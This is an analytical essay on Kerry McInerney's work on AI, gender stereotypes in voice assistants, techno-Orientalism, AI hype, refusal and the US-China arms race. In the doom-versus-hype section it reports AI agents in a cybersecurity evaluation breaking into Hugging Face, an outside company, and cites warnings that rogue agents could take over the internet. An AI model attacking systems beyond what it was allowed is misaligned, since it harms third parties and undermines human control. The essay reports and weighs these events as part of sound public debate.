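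Critics usually say that an obliging female voice teaches people to expect women to serve. UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and its fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026) contrasts assistants such as Siri with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advised doctors and had a male voice. The Mancunion's *Hey Siri, why are you a woman* (2022) recounts a complaint by UNESCO, the UN education and culture agency, that assistants met verbal abuse with "catch-me-if-you-can flirtation". Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in March 2021 and now asks users to choose, so the criticism in its original form no longer applies to Siri.

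Companies have a commercial defence for giving virtual assistants female voices. Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, reports that most people prefer a woman's voice. But that preference may itself come from the stereotype, in which case the companies are profiting from the stereotype. A team with many women might well choose the same voice if customers liked it better, so there are limits to what staffing can change.

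The evidence of harm is incomplete. When users insult a feminised assistant, this shows only how they treat the machine, and they may have insulted women before they owned an assistant. To find out whether the voice makes people treat women worse, researchers would have to give similar people assistants with different voices and observe how they treat women.

A different worry came up in Abbany's interview about *The Smart Wife* (2020), a book on domestic technology by Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy. A friendly female persona leads people to ask whether they trust the device, when they should ask whether they trust the corporation that collects their data. Changing the voice would not change the data collection. McInerney's podcast, The Good Robot, has also explored alternatives in *Re-imagining Voice Assistants with Stina Hasse Jørgensen and Frederik Juutilainen*, which starts from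 the idea that today's assistants are only one possible design.

### Asian stereotypes in AI imagery

In the title of the BBC's 2023 discussion, *Yellowface, AI and Asian stereotypes*, "Yellowface" refers to a novel by McInerney's fellow guest R. F. Kuang, not to an accusation by McInerney against AI. The BBC describes the novel as largely about plagiarism and publishing. McInerney sets out her argument about imagery in a "Hot Take" episode of The Good Robot, in which Drage mostly asks the questions.

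McInerney begins with Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), which argued that Western scholars portrayed the East as backward, feminine and barbaric, and so reassured themselves that the West was modern. In the 1980s, as Japan became a technological power, Western writers and film-makers began to portray it as futuristic too, usually in a frightening way. Scholars call this techno-Orientalism, which McInerney defines as treating parts of the East as "technologically very advanced but morally and culturally deficient". She sometimes avoids the word on radio because she worries that listeners will switch off.

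Her main example is *Blade Runner*, which uses a white film-maker's idea of Asia as decoration for a dystopia where people and machines are hard to tell apart. McInerney doesn't think the choice was an accident, because Americans and Britons have long stereotyped Asian people as machine-like. The artist Astria Suparak, whose work she recommends, has collected many similar cases. In Imaginary Worlds' *Asian Futures Without Asians*, Suparak discusses films such as *Looper* and *Alita: Battle Angel* that dress white characters in kimonos, sometimes to make them seem powerful or eccentric.

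A headcount like the one in the film study would miss much of this, because Asian imagery is common in these films with or without Asian characters. McInerney objects to what that imagery stands for. She contrasts this with the problem that Afrofuturism addresses, that science fiction often leaves Black people out of the future altogether. She acknowledges that Japan and China sometimes use the same images to sell themselves abroad. She speaks as a member of the Chinese diaspora whose family left China in the 1800s, so she expects people who grew up in China to see the subject differently.

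McInerney says these images dehumanise Asian people and encourage others to mistake economic policy for national character. She accepts criticism of labour conditions in Chinese factories, for example, but objects when critics treat mass production as an expression of Chinese culture. She is most concerned that people of Chinese descent in other countries are suspected of being agents of Beijing, a suspicion she connects with talk of an AI arms race.

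Her evidence for that harm is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage. She recalled that 88% of the people it prosecuted were of Chinese origin and that very few cases succeeded, and she said that it left many academics of Chinese descent afraid to apply for federal funding. (She dated it from 2018 to 2023, but the department ended it in February 2022.)

If her figures are right, the campaign did real damage, but they aren't evidence that films or pictures contributed to it. Governments have other reasons to worry about espionage, and McInerney grants that the United States has legitimate security interests. She argues that politicians can draw on a long history of racist fears to make China seem more threatening than a European rival would, not that *Blade Runner* led to prosecutions. Her argument is plausible but hard to test, and the film examples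 only illustrate it.

McInerney thinks that work on AI and anti-Asian racism has often focused too much on surface imagery. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, she is writing a book, tentatively titled *Yellow Techno-Peril*, about how the "Yellow Peril", the old fear that Asia would take over the West, affects the geopolitics of AI as well as the stories people tell about it.

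## Between doom and hype: what she tells the public to do about AI

In 2026 McInerney described much of her research as an attempt to "puncture both the positive and negative hype" around AI. In her interview with the University of Auckland, from about June, she attributed the positive hype to "Silicon Valley optimists" who praise new tools. She attributed the negative hype to "AI doomers", who say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, will end the world. She said she wanted people to feel able to use AI or refuse it, "rather than feeling like AI is inevitable".

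She had been talking about hype for some time. Speakers Corner's interview with her, *There's so much hype, mystique & myth around AI*, takes its title from her words. It probably dates from 2022 or 2023, since it lists only 19,000 downloads for her podcast.

In the Auckland interview, McInerney says that forecasts of catastrophe and of salvation both mislead people. She denies that AI's course is already settled, and she treats discrimination and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few Big Tech companies" as problems that need attention now.

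### Whether warnings of catastrophe are hype

A frightening claim is hype only if it exaggerates, and that depends on the evidence. People can take a severe risk seriously without predicting disaster. An engineer who gives a bridge a 5% chance of collapsing isn't predicting a collapse, but the council should still close the bridge. A position between two extremes isn't necessarily right either, because one extreme may be much nearer the truth.

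Events since the interview have strengthened the case for worry. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because this happened during a test, it is poor evidence that AI wants to harm anyone. But the agents attacked an outside company, which is close to what people who fear losing control of AI had warned about.

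Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development on 12 September, all within nine hours of one another. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went first, warning in an essay that rogue agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Later that month, company leaders told the United Nations that humans might lose control of AI systems or that the systems might fall into the wrong hands, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

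Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what the companies have to gain. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would expose "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the companies.

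These suspicions fit McInerney's distrust of Big Tech. Still, a company can profit from a true warning, and this one involved some sacrifice, since Altman ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also pointed out that endorsing a slowdown is far easier than carrying one out. The break-in is better evidence than the statements because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

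McInerney is not known to have replied to either event, and her Auckland interview came before both. She was due to give her keynote to responsible investors ten days after the lab leaders spoke. RIAA's programme lists "how worried should we be about AI?" among its questions but does not include her answer.

Her best defence may be that she is describing how such forecasts affect an audience. She said that both extremes make it easy to feel overwhelmed, and someone who expects either doom or paradise may see nothing left to decide. In September, though, the warnings seem to have prompted politicians to act. Berkowitz describes legislators begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session, while Senator Bernie Sanders pushed for a compulsory pause.

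In 2021 McInerney said on Radical AI's *Feminist AI 101 with Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth* that she was interested in activism that asks people to "profoundly reject" harmful technologies or to press pause on them. She had border control in mind rather than AGI, but like the people who fear AGI, she wants the public to be able to stop a technology.

### Whether present harms should come first

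Her claim about present harms doesn't depend on whether she is right about doom, because the audits of hiring software found unequal results in decisions that companies had already made.

Other academics take both existing and existential harms seriously. Like McInerney, Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, complained of a split between people who expect extinction and people who call it all hype. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), he told readers to be a bit sceptical of the "tech oligarchs" and their motives, and proposed a national AI institute to deal with both kinds of harm together. In *Expert Comment*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued that when AI companies call their own products an existential danger, the people whose money supports them should insist on something better than a promised economic boost. On that view, the warnings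 are a reason to scrutinise corporate power more closely.

The two lists of concerns still compete to some extent, because a legislature has limited time and a law against runaway agents doesn't help a woman whom a hiring tool rejects over a career gap. But the Hugging Face break-in belongs on both lists, because it had a victim in the present and raised the question of how much risk a powerful company should be free to take.

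McInerney sometimes overgeneralises about who AI harms. She told Radical AI that companies sell products once they are accurate enough, and that the people the products fail are "always" the most marginalised. The recent hiring experiments don't support "always", since most newer language models slightly favoured Black and female names. In the same interview, she drew two questions from feminism, "who is this for and what is at stake". These are easier to defend because an auditor can ask them without assuming the answer.

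### Inevitability and the choice to refuse

McInerney's claim that AI isn't inevitable is convincing about how institutions use AI, but much less so about whether the technology will advance. So many firms and governments are trying to build more powerful AI that somebody will probably keep doing it, but that doesn't mean a particular school, police force or employer has to use it.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, makes a similar case on a Carnegie Council podcast, arguing that technology reflects deliberate human decisions. Maria Alejandra Pinero De Plaza, an Australian health-equity researcher, is less hopeful. In *AI is already here* (2026), published on Research Communities by Springer Nature, she asks whether the greatest challenge is people's "limited capacity to influence its trajectory". They could both be right, because people decide what AI becomes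 but most people have no part in those decisions.

In 2021, McInerney's favourite example of refusal was a protest in Glasgow that week, in which a crowd surrounded an immigration van and stopped officials from taking two men to a detention centre. She found it heartening as proof that organising on the ground can work. However, the protest didn't involve AI, and it stopped one van on one day. The same tactic would be hard to use against software, which has no single vehicle for a crowd to block.

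She explained more fully what she would refuse when she turned to predictive policing, software that forecasts crime from past data. She said that the FBI had stated in 2013 that such tools would not try to predict domestic violence, because these were "crimes of passion". An engineer might respond by adding domestic violence to the model. McInerney called the FBI's idea misogynistic but rejected that remedy too, because a more complete system would still entrench what she sees as violent relations of power. On the other hand, she praised an app that lets people practise difficult conversations about female genital cutting. So she would refuse some uses of AI outright and welcome others. (The line "we can all say no", from the same episode, is Drage's.)

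Refusing AI is hardest for people who need something from whoever is using it. If 1,000 people apply for a job and 20 decline an automated interview, the employer still has 980 candidates, while each of the 20 has probably lost the chance of getting the job. An employee who refuses a monitoring tool may risk dismissal. McInerney implicitly concedes this when she calls for a right to opt out of AI assessment without penalty, since nobody would need that right if refusing already carried no penalty.

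McInerney and Drage's *Reprogram*, a book from Princeton University Press, includes "union workers who are collectively standing up to Big Tech's overreach", according to its description. Workers have more leverage when they act together, because an employer can replace one objector far more easily than a whole workforce. Job applicants are in a weaker position because they don't know one another and compete for the same post, so they would need a law or a union willing to bargain over hiring.

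Organisers are also active outside workplaces. According to the University of Auckland's *Let's save AI use for solutions, not gimmicks* (2026), Karen Hao, the journalist McInerney interviewed in May, recently co-founded The AI Resist List, a website that catalogues civil action against building AI whatever the consequences. The list is good evidence that people object, but it can't show how often they succeed unless it tracks outcomes.

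McInerney also expects executives to act. She told Radical AI that change in companies often comes down to "the political will of the leadership", and complained that institutions blame structural problems for things their leaders could start to fix. In 2026 she sounded more doubtful, warning that good uses of AI "might not always line up with Big Tech's profit imperative".

### The arms race with China

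People who think that refusing AI is too risky often argue that if American companies stop, Chinese ones will carry on. Writers call this view of AI development as a contest between states an AI arms race. McInerney criticised it in 2021 in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. Her main example was the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had declared that "we must win the AI competition".

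Part of her objection is practical and comes from Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh. If governments believe that the winner takes everything, they have a reason to cut corners on safety. They also trust each other less, and may resort to cyberattacks or target a rival's AI researchers.

Colonial powers treated machinery as proof of a superior civilisation, so a contest over technology easily becomes a contest over whose civilisation is better. McInerney cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1993 that clashes between civilisations are harder to settle than political or economic ones because people can't change what they are. She thinks the commission's talk of a "values competition" follows the same logic. If China threatens the West merely by existing, no Chinese concession could end the race. Old fears of the "Yellow Peril" give this view its emotional force.

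She still condemned China's persecution of the Uyghurs and called concern about the state's use of AI for surveillance and repression "urgent and necessary".

Companies have found the language useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology firms began to use competition with China to head off regulation. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. In February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Palantir's chief technology officer told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Povolny (2025) quotes him in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* and objects to such talk on grounds close to McInerney's.

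The opposing security argument is about timing. Amodei wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down by no more than American companies' lead, and that beyond this point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". With a six-month lead, American labs would stay in front after a two-month delay but not after an eight-month one. This reasoning doesn't depend on race or civilisation and would apply to any hostile state with a strong AI industry. McInerney's history may therefore explain why arms-race language catches on, but it can't show that the worry is mistaken.

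Her better answer is about cooperation. Amodei accepted that a safety regime works properly only if authoritarian governments join it. McInerney cites ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who argue that perceived cultural differences between East and West already hold back cooperation on AI. If they are right, politicians who call the conflict unavoidable make it harder to reach the agreement that Amodei says is needed.

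The main dispute is whether any such agreement is possible, and the signs in 2026 were poor. Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Lensen would love to see a global agreement but found it hard to imagine in current politics. He noted that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer succeeded because there was a clear alternative and acting cost much less. It isn't clear that either condition holds for AI.

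### What she would build instead

McInerney's positive proposals start from a question she and Drage asked their podcast guests, "what is good technology?" Contributors to Drage and McInerney's *The Good Robot Book* disagree about the answer. Some want AI to include more people, while others would step back from new technologies and leave social media. A public body couldn't write rules from the question alone, but it could refuse to buy a system until the seller had said who would benefit from it.

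Her proposal for small, locally suited AI is more definite. She made it in the 2024 World Service programme that iono.fm lists as "Can feminism fix the internet?". A small system for one language community, for instance, could reflect how its members speak, and they would know whom to complain to when it failed. But local control isn't necessarily fair, since an employer that trains a small model on its own past hires may end up repeating its old prejudices. Small developers may also depend on a large company's model, which would leave much of the power with that company.

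Lensen came to a similar conclusion about New Zealand, which can't compete to build the largest models. He wants it to become a "critical and responsible" adopter, and he regards New Zealanders' unusually high distrust of AI as a good thing. This approach fits McInerney's wish for people to choose deliberately, and it would be easier for a small country than building its own systems.

In *From algorithms to oceans* (McInerney, 2024), a Radio 3 essay, she drew on two years of living at sea, which taught her values she wants to apply to the development of AI. She examined the promises of the "sustainable AI" movement, which is concerned with AI's environmental impact, and the visions of the future in two novels, Chen Qiufan's *Waste Tide* and Larissa Lai's *Salt Fish Girl*.

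Efficiency gains alone may not be enough to fulfil such promises. If engineers halve the energy each answer takes but people ask for three times as many, total energy use rises by half. Local effects can also be hard to check. The University of Auckland reports that critics of a proposed $3.5 billion data centre in Southland, New Zealand, say its arrangements for power and water are unclear.

Indigenous thought is easier to find in the books she has edited than in the broadcaster's description of the essay. *Feminist AI* has a chapter by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, who use Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota knowledge to propose reciprocal relations between people and computers. McInerney helped bring their idea to readers as an editor of the book.

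### The books and their reception

*Feminist AI* (2023), the most academic of her three books, is a 432-page Oxford University Press collection that she edited with Jude Browne, Stephen Cave and Drage. It came out of a project on gender and technology that ran from October 2020 to October 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In her own chapter, McInerney develops her case against predictive policing.

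In a review for *Tecnoscienza* also titled *Feminist AI*, Johnson (2025) called the collection "a true tour de force". Her main criticism was that only three chapters were free to read at first, although all of them now appear to be. She also hoped the word "feminist" wouldn't deter colleagues who study technology without using feminist theory. Harrison, in another review titled *Feminist AI*, admired the collection's mixture of history, critique and alternatives, and compared its potential reach to that of Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*.

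Neither reviewer disputes the book's arguments. Both already value feminist theory as a way to study technology, so their praise is better evidence of the collection's quality than of whether it would persuade an engineer or an economist. Harrison lists the price as $85, so the general public was also unlikely to buy it.

*The Good Robot* (2024) probably suited that audience better. McInerney and Drage asked feminist scholars, technologists and activists for short essays on the podcast's questions, with topics including Buddhist ideas for making AI compassionate. Gates Cambridge quotes a description of the book as "opening a new space of discussion on digital technologies", but this reads like a cover endorsement and shouldn't count as a review.

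McInerney and Drage wrote *Reprogram* themselves, so it should be the best guide to what they jointly believe. In April 2024 AIhub announced it for 2026 with the subtitle *Why Big Tech is Broken and How Feminism Can Fix It*. Booksellers now list it as just *Reprogram*. Its exact publication date is unclear, but it is probably out, because the Finnish bookshop Suomalainen lists it as in stock. It has no known independent reviews. Its description says it explains why changing AI "isn't just necessary but possible", and reviewers can test that claim by checking whether its examples show people changing what companies do.

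Readers could easily confuse it with *What If We Got AI Right?* (Drage, 2026), which Profile Books published on 16 July. That book also brings feminism into the debate about AI's future, but Drage wrote it alone.
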